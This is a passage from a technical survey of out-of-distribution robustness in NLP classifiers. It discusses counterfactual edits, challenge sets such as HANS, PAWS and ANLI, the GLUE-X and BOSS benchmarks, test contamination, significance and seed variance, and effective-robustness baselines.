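The edits stop the model from relying on the shortcut, but they also stop it from using $m_2$. When only $m_2$ is available, the model trained on plain data gets the answer right, while the model trained on edits doesn't favor any answer. Joshi and He prove a similar result for a linear model with normally distributed features. Under their assumptions, edits do more harm than good unless they cover more than about 77% of the meaning's signal, measured by its squared length.

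They tested the idea by training RoBERTa on one type of edit at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the scores are averages over five seeds.

| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on word replacements | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SNLI | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Insertions only | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Word replacements only | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Training on one type of edit improved performance on that type and reduced it on the others. When Joshi and He mixed more types while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose, even though each type had fewer examples.

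The human edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, because negation words predicted "contradiction" even more strongly in the edited data than in SNLI. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on unedited data. Huang and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy when the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" was added to the hypothesis.

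This may explain why the edits helped with sentiment and not with inference. Making a whole review positive usually takes changes in several places, which together cover much of the text that expresses the opinion. Changing a single word can reverse an inference label, so a minimal edit leaves most of the relevant features untouched. The difference in results may also come partly from the model, because the sentiment experiments used BERT rather than RoBERTa.

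Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, tried to fix the problem during training by adding two penalties. One favours features that are useful in both the original and the edited data, and the other keeps the model's internal representations of the unedited content in each pair similar. With human edits, the penalties raised RoBERTa's average on MNLI from 71.0% to 72.7%, a modest gain that required no new examples.

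### Counterfactuals written by programs

Automatic edits avoid the cost of human ones, but their quality varies widely. Fan and colleagues compared human edits of film reviews with two sets that programs generated using WordNet, a dictionary of related words. They fine-tuned BERT on each set and averaged its accuracy across SST-2, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

| Training data | IMDb | Average of the three other datasets |
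|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| With human edits | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| With the first automatic set | 55.1 | 81.2 |
| With the second automatic set | 87.1 | 86.8 |

The second automatic set gave less than half the gain of the human edits. The first set lowered accuracy on shifted data and brought accuracy on IMDb close to chance. Wrong labels could cause this, but they are unlikely to be the only cause, because the two extra penalties raised IMDb accuracy to 80.4% without changing the data.

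Language models can make larger and more varied changes to a text than dictionary substitution can. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) steered a language model towards the opposite sentiment while keeping its output similar to the original document. The resulting loose counterfactuals contain more new wording than minimal edits do. Adding them to the training data improved sentiment classification both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, in some settings more than human edits did.

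Looser rewriting addresses the lack of variety that Huang and colleagues measured, but makes it less certain that the new label fits the new text. Joshi and He suggest having a generative model fill in different parts of a sentence and people label the results.

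## Out-of-distribution test sets and what they test

Scores on out-of-distribution tests are hard to compare because the tests differ in how many labels they use, how common each label is and how their makers chose the items. The table shows what a model would score on six of these tests if it always gave the same answer.

| Test set | Source of the items | Labels | Best score for a constant answer |
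|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | sentence templates | 2 | 50% |
| PAWS-QQP | questions with swapped words | 2 | 68.7% |
| PAWS-Wiki | Wikipedia sentences with swapped words or back-translation | 2 | 55.8% |
| ANLI | hypotheses that people wrote to fool a model | 3 | 33.3% |
| Counterfactual IMDb | film reviews that crowd workers reversed | 2 | about 50% |
| IMDb contrast set | the same reviews, reversed by researchers | 2 | about 50% |

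### HANS: sentence templates

McCoy and colleagues built HANS around three shortcuts. The first is guessing "entailment" from word overlap. The other two are narrower versions for hypotheses copied whole from the premise, either as an unbroken stretch or as a complete clause or phrase. For each shortcut, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, such as guessing that "The lawyer by the actor ran" entails "The actor ran". They generated 1,000 items from each template, or 30,000 in all.

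HANS also uses a vocabulary chosen to rule out other cues. Any noun in the core vocabulary is a plausible subject or object of any verb, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it is implausible. HANS has two labels and MNLI has three, so a prediction of "contradiction" or "neutral" counts as "not entailment".

Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76% on a sample of it, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier experiment. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on the entailed items and 0% on the non-entailed ones. The crowd workers did about equally well on both (75% and 77%), so the shortcuts probably do not explain their mistakes.

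A good score on one template is weak evidence that a model will do well on another, even a similar one. BERT recognised 49% of the time that a sentence like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not entail "The doctor resigned", but it never recognised that such a sentence does not entail "The lawyer danced".

A good score also means less if the training data contained similar items. BERT did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data. When they left some templates out of the added data, the results on those templates were mixed. BERT scored 0% on one of them, passives where the premise entails the hypothesis, probably because the added data still contained many passives where it does not.

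### PAWS: swapped words

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) uses a program to rearrange the words of real sentences. The program labels each word with its part of speech, or with a type such as "location" if it is a name. It then swaps words with the same label and keeps the result if a language model assigns it almost as high a probability as the original. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?", which is not a paraphrase. People corrected the grammar, and five raters judged whether the two sentences in each pair were paraphrases. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

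PAWS-QQP contains 12,665 pairs made from QQP's questions, so its topics and style match the training data. However, shared words are a weaker sign that two questions are paraphrases. QQP has about 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words, and 80% of them are paraphrases, compared with only 31.3% of the pairs in PAWS-QQP.

A model that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score 68.7% on the whole PAWS set. Published results come from a development section of 677 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues do not give a separate balance for it, so 68.7% is only approximate for that section. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 33.5%, and none of the six models they tested reached 40%. Tu and colleagues reported PAWS scores from 36.1% to 45.9%, also well below what always answering "not a paraphrase" would score.

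Scores this low do show that models trained on QQP treat shared words as a sign of a paraphrase. An improvement that stays below 68.7%, however, can come from a change of habit alone. Suppose that a model cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart and answers "paraphrase" for a random share $q$ of them. Its accuracy is

$$0.313\,q+0.687\,(1-q)=0.687-0.374\,q$$

If $q$ falls from 87% to 61%, accuracy rises from 36.1% to 45.9%. This increase matches the whole gain Tu and colleagues got by adding related datasets, although their experiment does not show whether that gain came from a fall in $q$.

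Zhang and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on how readily a model labels pairs as paraphrases. It is 100 if the model ranks every paraphrase above every other pair and about 31 if it ranks them at random. BERT scored 35.1 after training on QQP, so it could barely distinguish paraphrases from other pairs. Adding about 12,000 PAWS-QQP pairs to its training data raised its score to 83.1 and its accuracy to 85.0%.

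PAWS-Wiki is more balanced because it adds back-translated sentences, most of which are paraphrases. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on PAWS-Wiki itself, BERT reached 90.4% accuracy, while a model that largely ignores word order scored 55.8%, the same as always choosing the more common label.

### ANLI: items written to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) had crowd workers write examples to fool a live model. Each worker saw a short passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. If the model answered correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had fooled the model, and only confirmed cases went into the test set.

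In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." The correct label is "entailment", but the model predicted "neutral".

ANLI has three rounds, with 3,200 test items in total and equal numbers of each label. Workers wrote the items to fool BERT-large in the first round and several versions of RoBERTa in the other two. The passages in the first two rounds all come from Wikipedia, while the third round adds news, fiction, speech and instructions.

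BERT-large scores 0% on the first round of ANLI because the test was built only from its mistakes. Confirmed mistakes made up 18% of the hypotheses workers wrote in that round and between 8% and 9% in each of the other two. A low ANLI score is therefore not an estimate of how often a model fails on difficult text.

### Small edits that flip the label

Counterfactual IMDb and the IMDb contrast set both use real film reviews edited just enough to reverse the label. For counterfactual IMDb, Kaushik and colleagues had two crowd workers edit each review and kept one version at random. One worker changed "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing". Its test set has 488 reviews.

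A classifier that relies on words the editors had no reason to change will often assign the same label to the original and edited versions of a review. A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on edited ones, while BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

The edited reviews also have a recognisable style, which BERT learned to tell from that of original reviews with 77.3% accuracy. After training on both kinds, BERT scored 95.1% on edited test reviews and 88.5% on originals. The edited test set is therefore close to in-distribution for a model trained on such edits, so the gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence that the edits help on shifted data.

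Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who built a dataset also edit its test items. For IMDb, three researchers rewrote the same 488 reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers had edited. In one, "extremely tolerant" became "extremely amused" and "quite sick" became "quite happy". BERT scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the researchers' versions, while people scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edits had not made the reviews much harder to understand. The crowd workers' versions were easier for BERT. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, a BERT model that scored 93.2% on the originals scored 88.3% on the crowd workers' versions.

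Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of reviews for which a model gets both versions right. Always giving the same answer scores 0%, and random guessing scores 25%. BERT scored 77.8%, so it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%, so it almost never got both wrong. Its mistakes usually came from giving both versions the same label.

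Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model fails but cannot confirm that it understands the task. The same is true of the other tests, because none includes every relevant change. Even a single review can be edited in many ways. When two workers edited the same review for Kaushik and colleagues, the words they changed overlapped by only about 25% on average.

Passing one kind of test also doesn't reliably predict passing the others. Boglioni and colleagues compared how accuracy on seven shifted inference sets, including HANS, PAWS and ANLI, changed during fine-tuning. After they removed the effect of in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on two sets could move in the same direction for one model and in opposite directions for another.

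### GLUE-X: eight tasks in one benchmark

A benchmark combines many tests to measure performance more broadly than challenge sets, which isolate particular failures. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pairs eight GLUE tasks with 15 out-of-distribution datasets. Models train on GLUE's data and on none from the new domains. Of the 21 models tested, the researchers fine-tuned 19 and gave the other two, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, examples in the prompt.

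The scores of the 19 fine-tuned models fell by an average of 20.05%, in relative terms, from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, a drop of 14.6 points or 16.3%. The in-distribution scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers also used in-distribution results to choose the training settings.

The table shows where ELECTRA-large lost accuracy. SICK is a set of sentence pairs. The grammar score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

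| Training data | Shifted test data | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 97.3 | 94.7 |
| MNLI (inference) | unfamiliar MNLI genres, SNLI, SICK | 89.3 | 76.9 |
| QNLI (whether a text answers a question) | NewsQA | 93.7 | 80.4 |
| RTE (inference) | SciTail, HANS | 88.5 | 78.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | QQP, Twitter | 92.6 | 70.0 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | MRPC, Twitter | 89.8 | 77.2 |
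| STS-B (similarity) | SICK | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| CoLA (grammar) | Grammar Test | 74.3 | 37.9 |

The falls range from 2.6 points on sentiment to 36.5 on grammar, which accounts for almost a third of the fall in the average. Yang and colleagues made Grammar Test by filling the blanks in school English exams with right and wrong answers. One unacceptable item is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." The answer is unacceptable because it contradicts itself, so the test may have changed the task as well as the source of the text. People also scored only 59.0 on Grammar Test.

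Across all eight tasks, the human average on shifted data is 81.3 in the paper's introduction and 80.1 in its main table, because the paper contains two sets of human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP. Human scores fell by about 8% between the original and shifted data, roughly half as much as ELECTRA-large's, so part of the model's fall may come from harder or less clearly labelled items rather than a failure to generalise.

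The averages also mix different kinds of shift. For example, the RTE score combines science questions with HANS, so a gain in accuracy on one could mask a loss on the other.

### BOSS: choosing distant and difficult datasets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that earlier researchers often chose datasets because they were popular, without checking that the shift was substantial. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted ones. They chose the datasets by three rules:

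1. The training dataset should be large and varied, so that a model can learn the task from it.
2. The shifted datasets should come from different sources and differ from the training data in meaning.
3. Accuracy should fall sharply on the shifted datasets.

To measure similarity, they used SimCSE, a model that turns a text $x$ into a vector $e(x)$. They averaged the vectors over each dataset and compared the averages:

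$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=100\cdot\frac{c_A\cdot c_B}{\|c_A\|\,\|c_B\|},\qquad c_A=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}e(x)$$

To measure difficulty, they fine-tuned T5-large, a text-generating model with 738 million weights, on the training dataset and tested it on each candidate test set. For sentiment analysis, they trained it on Amazon reviews from 29 product categories.

| Test data | Similarity to Amazon | Labels | Accuracy |
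|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 3 | 90.9% |
| DSC (product reviews) | 86.0 | 2 | 95.6% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 36.7 | 2 | 92.7% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 49.2 | 3 | 89.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | 33.7 | 3 | 75.2% |
| SemEval (Twitter posts) | 24.7 | 3 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent (partly written to fool a model) | 57.3 | 3 | 47.4% |

Yuan and colleagues chose SST, SemEval and DynaSent. Their figures also show a weakness in the popular practice of training sentiment classifiers on SST-2 and testing them on IMDb, or the reverse. The similarity between IMDb and SST, the source of SST-2, is 84.62, which confirms that the shift was mild when Yi and colleagues used this pair to test adversarial training. Some shift remains, because SST's texts average 19 words and IMDb's about 230.

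The difference in accuracy is a weaker reason to choose SST over IMDb than it seems. The version of SST used here includes neutral texts, while IMDb has only positive and negative ones, so the extra label may explain part of the 17.5-point difference.

Similarity is also a poor predictor of difficulty. DynaSent and Yelp are the most similar pair, at 88.99, yet the same model scored 42 points lower on DynaSent than on Yelp. Averaging vectors over a dataset can reveal a change of topic, but it is little help in detecting whether a shortcut still works. PAWS-QQP would probably score as almost identical to QQP, because swapping words in a question doesn't change its topic.

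### Choosing tests by a model's failures

One objection to BOSS's third rule is that a test chosen because one model does badly on it will reflect that model's weaknesses. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues did not use models in their editing. They argue that even seeing a model's answers while editing can bias the new items towards that model's peculiarities.

ANLI provides evidence for the objection. The table shows BERT and RoBERTa after training on SNLI and MNLI only.

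| Model | MNLI | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa outperforms BERT on MNLI and on the round written to fool BERT, but does worse than BERT on the rounds written to fool RoBERTa. The ranking in each round therefore depends partly on which model's mistakes were used to build the test.

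This makes it harder to judge a robustness method, because a method can raise its score on a test made up of a vanilla model's mistakes just by making different mistakes. On the first round, even random guessing would beat BERT by 33 points. In the second round, the workers faced several RoBERTa models that differed only in their seeds, with one chosen at random for each attempt. RoBERTa trained on the same data scored 19.3% on the resulting test rather than zero, because an item that fooled one seed did not always fool another.

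The objection has limits, though. A score of 19.3% is still well below chance, and Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers mostly found weaknesses common to that type of model. BERT also scored below chance on the later rounds, at about 29%, so the two models share some weaknesses. BOSS is less exposed to this problem than ANLI because Yuan and colleagues chose whole datasets rather than single items, and had to take each dataset from a different source, which limited their choice.

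The fall in accuracy on BOSS can't be used to estimate the fall under a typical change of domain, because the datasets were chosen partly for causing a large one. Easy shifts leave even a good method little room to improve accuracy. On GLUE-X's sentiment task, for example, ELECTRA-large loses very little accuracy.

### What is out of distribution for a current model?

Pre-training makes it unclear what counts as out-of-distribution, because a text can fall outside the fine-tuning distribution and still have appeared in the pre-training data. This was already true of BERT, which was pre-trained on Wikipedia, the source of many ANLI passages. But BERT was released in 2018, before HANS, PAWS and ANLI, so its pre-training data cannot have included their labelled items.

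Developers trained later models on far larger collections of web text, often without disclosing their contents. These collections may include the test items and their answers, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model can answer from memory, so its score no longer measures how well it handles new data. Contamination can also hide the effect of a robustness method, because the method has little left to improve if the vanilla model has already memorized the answers.

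Yang and colleagues warn that the training data for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have included the datasets in GLUE-X. GPT-3.5 scored 78.4 on the original GLUE data and 66.9 on the shifted data. But the researchers had not fine-tuned it on GLUE, so the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets as much as their distance from the model's training data.

In 2025, Boglioni and colleagues used two existing methods to try to check their generative models for contamination. Min-K%++ looks for texts in which even the least expected words are unusually probable under the model. *Time Travel in LLMs* gives the model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. Most of the results were inconclusive. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not simply memorised the test sets, though the models could still have seen some of the test data.

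Open training data did not solve the problem either. Anyone can download the text used to train OLMo2, one of the two model families tested, but searching such a large collection for test items was harder than expected because most methods require an enormous index.

Two experiments from 2026 avoid the search by using synthetic data. Yang and Park use geometric statements and invented facts, and *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* uses artificial languages. Synthetic data gives much better control over what is new to the model, but it is very different from the reviews and questions a deployed classifier has to handle.

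## Telling a real gain from noise and from better in-distribution accuracy

A higher score on shifted data does not always mean that a method has made the model more robust. The test items may happen to suit the method, the training run may have been lucky, or the method may have made the model slightly better at the task on all data. HiddenCut, which removes spans of hidden states, is a useful case to check because Chen and colleagues report that it beat both baselines on all five of their challenge sets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on three GLUE tasks and tested it on the challenge sets without training on them.

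| Test set | Training data | Items | Vanilla | Span Cutoff | HiddenCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set | SST-2 | 588 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| Counterfactual IMDb | SST-2 | 733 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| PAWS-QQP | QQP | 669 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| HANS | MNLI | 30,000 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 71.2 |
| ANLI, first round | MNLI | 1,000 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 32.8 |

Chen and colleagues also show a few individual predictions. Vanilla RoBERTa classified "I would rate 8 stars out of 20" as positive, while the HiddenCut model classified it as negative. They attribute the difference to HiddenCut spreading attention more evenly, so that the model uses the scale as well as the stars. Hand-picked examples can suggest a mechanism, but they are weak evidence of how often it works.

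The paper describes the improvements as significant, but it gives one score per method and reports no significance test, number of runs or measure of spread. Readers therefore have to estimate the uncertainty themselves.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the items that its makers could have collected, and another sample would give a different score. If two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ each answer a separate random sample of $n$ items, the standard error of the difference is

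$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the IMDb contrast set, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(0.130+0.107)/588}\approx0.020$, or 2.0 points. Two equally good models would differ by more than two standard errors in about 5% of such comparisons, the usual threshold for significance.

| Test set | Gain over vanilla | Extra items correct | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
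|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set | 3.2 | 19 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Counterfactual IMDb | 2.0 | 15 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PAWS-QQP | 3.1 | 21 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| HANS | 3.4 | 1,020 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| ANLI, first round | 1.6 | 16 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Only the gain on HANS passes the threshold, but its standard error is underestimated because the formula assumes independent items. HANS has 1,000 items from each of 30 templates, and a model that fails one item from a template tends to fail many of the others. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by multiplying the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between two of them. With $m=1{,}000$, a correlation of 0.02 raises the standard error to 1.7 points, which makes the gain slightly less than two standard errors.

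Two of the gains would mean little even if they were statistically significant. HiddenCut's 32.8% on ANLI is below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. On PAWS-QQP, the whole gain could come from answering "paraphrase" less often, since a model guessing at random would gain as much by giving that answer 73% of the time instead of 81%.

All five differences favour HiddenCut. If the tests were independent, this would happen by luck one time in 32. But the five scores come from models fine-tuned on only three datasets, and the two IMDb sets contain edits of the same reviews, so the tests are not independent. Three independent results would all favour HiddenCut by luck one time in eight.

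### What a paired test would need

Treating the scores as separate samples usually overstates the uncertainty, because both models answered the same items. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard alternative, McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one of the two models gets right. If HiddenCut alone is right on $b$ items and vanilla alone on $c$, the statistic is

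$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The difference is significant at the 5% level if this value exceeds 3.84. We can calculate $b-c$ from the published scores, and it is about 19 for the contrast set, but we can't calculate $b+c$. The gain on the contrast set would be significant if exactly one of the two models was right on at most about 16% of the items. The limit is 17% for PAWS-QQP, 8% for counterfactual IMDb and 7% for ANLI.

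The gains on the contrast set and PAWS-QQP might pass this test. The ANLI gain probably would not, since two BERT models that differed only in their seeds gave different labels to about 7% of MNLI's in-distribution items, which are much easier than ANLI's. Running the test would require the predictions of both models being compared for every item.

Small test sets also miss real improvements. The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share $d$ of the items, the smallest gain that a paired test can detect with 80% power is about $2.8\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of items. For 588 items and $d=0.15$, that is 4.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain at the same $d$ would take about 2,900 items.

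Low power also means that significant results tend to exaggerate the true gain. In the same example, a measured gain has to reach 3.1 points to be significant, so a method with a true gain of 1.5 points could reach significance only if its measured gain were more than twice the true one.

Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the GLUE improvements they collected had adequate statistical power. For the SST-2 test set, which has 1,821 sentences, they estimated a minimum detectable improvement of 1.02 points over the best model at the time. Papers that claimed a new record on SST-2 reported an average improvement of 0.57 points.

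### Seeds

A paired test on two trained models shows whether those two models differ, but not whether the training methods do, because another seed would have produced different models. The hundred BERTs that McCoy and colleagues trained are an extreme example of this variation between seeds, but the problem is not limited to BERT.

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of model with ten seeds each. Scores on the standard SNLI and MNLI development sets varied little between seeds, but the best and worst runs differed by about 4 points on HANS and 10 points on a test of numerical reasoning. For RoBERTa-base, the model that HiddenCut uses, the standard deviation on HANS was about nine times that on MNLI, even though HANS has three times as many items.

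Zhou and colleagues explain this by splitting the variance of the accuracy into two parts. If $c_i$ is 1 when a run gets item $i$ right and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy})=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(c_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(c_i,c_j)\Big]$$

The first sum measures how much single predictions vary between runs, and the second measures how much they vary together. The second accounts for most of the variance on the unstable tests. Suppose the model classifies each HANS item correctly in 70% of runs. If the items varied independently, the score would have a standard deviation of only 0.26 points. An average correlation of 0.001 between items would raise it to 1.5 points. Adding items from the same templates would not help, because the covariance would remain.

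A range of 4 points over ten runs suggests a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the difference between one run of each method has a standard deviation of $1.3\sqrt2\approx1.8$ points. If Chen and colleagues ran each method once, even their 3.4-point gain on HANS is slightly less than two standard deviations.

More runs would settle the question fairly cheaply. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ with 80% power when runs have standard deviation $s$, each method needs roughly

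$$16\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With $s=1.3$, that is three runs for a gain of 3.4 points and 27 for a gain of one point. Three runs give a poor estimate of the spread, though, so five is a more sensible minimum. Extra seeds also do nothing about a small test set. Fifty runs on the same 588 reviews would still leave the sampling error of those reviews.

### Effective robustness

A gain that passes both checks may still come entirely from better in-distribution accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% in-distribution to 75% on shifted data, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data, but a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy might be expected to score higher than 76%.

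They therefore fit a baseline curve $\beta$ to models trained without any robustness method. It gives the OOD accuracy to expect at each level of ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above the curve:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big)$$

This number can be positive for a useless method, because a method that lowers both accuracies can still end up above the curve. Taori and colleagues found this in adversarially trained image models tested on small changes between video frames. The models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the ResNet50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted data than a ResNet50 without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call this difference in shifted accuracy relative robustness and argue that a useful method should improve both measures.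 The gains in the HiddenCut table measure relative robustness only.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models and found that on many shifts a straight line predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy almost perfectly. Models trained with different settings, for different lengths of time or on different amounts of data fell on the same line. A regulariser might therefore raise OOD accuracy only as much as any other method with the same gain in ID accuracy would.

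Their lines use a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the corresponding point on a normal curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})$$

The probit transform stretches the ends of the accuracy scale, so going from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

### A line fitted to GLUE-X

The scores that Yang and colleagues published for 19 fine-tuned models on GLUE-X can serve as a worked example. The averages include correlations as well as accuracies and cover a narrow range, so a plain line is adequate here. The 19 models average 84.0 on GLUE and 67.2 on the shifted data, and least squares gives

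$$\beta(x)=67.2+1.20\,(x-84.0)$$

The line explains 93% of the variation in the OOD averages.

| Model | ID | OOD | OOD predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 85.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 | 71.6 | 71.8 | −0.2 |
| ELECTRA-base | 85.9 | 67.8 | 69.5 | −1.7 |
| T5-small | 80.4 | 65.4 | 62.8 | +2.6 |

RoBERTa-large scores 2.9 points higher than RoBERTa-base on shifted data, but its better ID score accounts for all of the difference. T5-small has the most effective robustness of the four but the lowest OOD score, so RoBERTa-large is still the better choice for use. The models typically lie about a point from the line, so an effective robustness of half a point is not evidence of a real gain.

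HiddenCut raised RoBERTa-base's average on the GLUE development sets by 1.5 points. Multiplying that gain by the slope predicts a gain of about 1.8 points on GLUE-X, even if HiddenCut adds no special robustness. Chen and colleagues used different OOD tests, so this line cannot be applied to their results. Their ID gains were 1.0 point on SST-2, 0.1 on QQP and 0.6 on MNLI. The QQP gain is far too small to explain a 3-point gain on PAWS-QQP unless the baseline is extremely steep. HANS may have no reliable baseline, since models with nearly identical MNLI scores differ widely on it.

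### When the trend is not a line

A straight line relating in-distribution performance to performance on shifted data is the wrong baseline for some language tasks. Yuan and colleagues traced this relationship on BOSS by varying model size, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and the number of trainable weights, and found three main patterns.

| Pattern | Where it appeared | OOD score as the ID score rises |
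|---|---|---|
| Linear | sentiment, recognising names, most tests of detecting toxic comments | rises steadily, but more slowly than the ID score |
| Piecewise linear | question answering | rises slowly up to a turning point, then quickly |
| V-shaped | mainly natural language inference | falls up to a turning point, then rises |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that in question answering, models learn shortcuts first and more general knowledge of the task later. For inference, they suggest that a moderately capable model gets better at a "distractor task", such as detecting word overlap, before it can ignore that task. They don't directly test either explanation. The V-shaped trend from MNLI to ANLI is also shallow, because accuracy stays between about 28% and 38% on a test where chance is 33%.

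Past the turning point in these curves for question answering, a small in-distribution gain comes with a large out-of-distribution gain. If the baseline were a single straight line, a method that only helped the model train further would therefore appear to improve robustness.

On one pair of datasets, models that were better at detecting toxicity in Civil Comments, a collection of public online comments, were consistently worse at detecting it in AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by attacking such comments with an algorithm. They suggest that the models that did better on Civil Comments relied more on shortcuts, which the attacks removed.

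A small change to the toy model gives the same result. Suppose the meaning feature matches the label in 90% of examples everywhere, while the shortcut matches it in 95% of the training data and 5% of the shifted data. A model that follows the shortcut scores 95% ID and 5% OOD. A model that follows the meaning scores 90% on both, so it does better on shifted data despite being 5 points less accurate in-distribution.

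Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because of the models they chose. On images of tissue samples from different hospitals, they found that ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell as training continued. The pattern disappeared when they kept only models trained for the same number of passes over the data and plotted all the pre-training seeds together. They also point to an inverse pattern in the inference results of Gokhale and colleagues.

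Noisy labels can also reverse the relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the correlation on coloured digits was positive when few training labels were wrong but negative when many were. On noisy satellite images, it stayed positive if training stopped before the model had fitted the wrong labels.

On GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution performance for most tasks, but an inverse one for the paraphrase dataset MRPC. A baseline therefore has to use the same pair of datasets as the claimed gain, and include models fine-tuned without the method being tested that cover a wide range of ID scores.

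### Does a gain on one test carry over to another?

Effective robustness is measured on one shifted dataset at a time. In December 2025, Boglioni and colleagues tested whether it carries over from one dataset to another, using their OPT and OLMo2 models and eight natural language inference datasets. They left out the neutral examples because the use of that label varies across datasets.

During each fine-tuning run, they measured all the scores at several checkpoints (saved versions of the model). If $s_t^{\mathrm{ID}}$ is the ID score at checkpoint $t$ and $s_t^{d}$ is the score on shifted dataset $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the second from the first. They then correlated what was left over:

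$$e_t^{d}=s_t^{d}-f^{d}\big(s_t^{\mathrm{ID}}\big),\qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2}=\mathrm{corr}\big(e^{d_1},e^{d_2}\big)$$

The residual $e_t^d$ is similar to a checkpoint's effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from the model's own training runs. If a checkpoint's ID score predicts 70% on HANS and it scores 73%, the residual is +3 points. A positive partial correlation $\rho^{d_1,d_2}$ means that checkpoints that score higher than predicted on one dataset tend to do so on the other. Without controlling for ID score, the two datasets' scores could be correlated only because both rise as the model learns the task.

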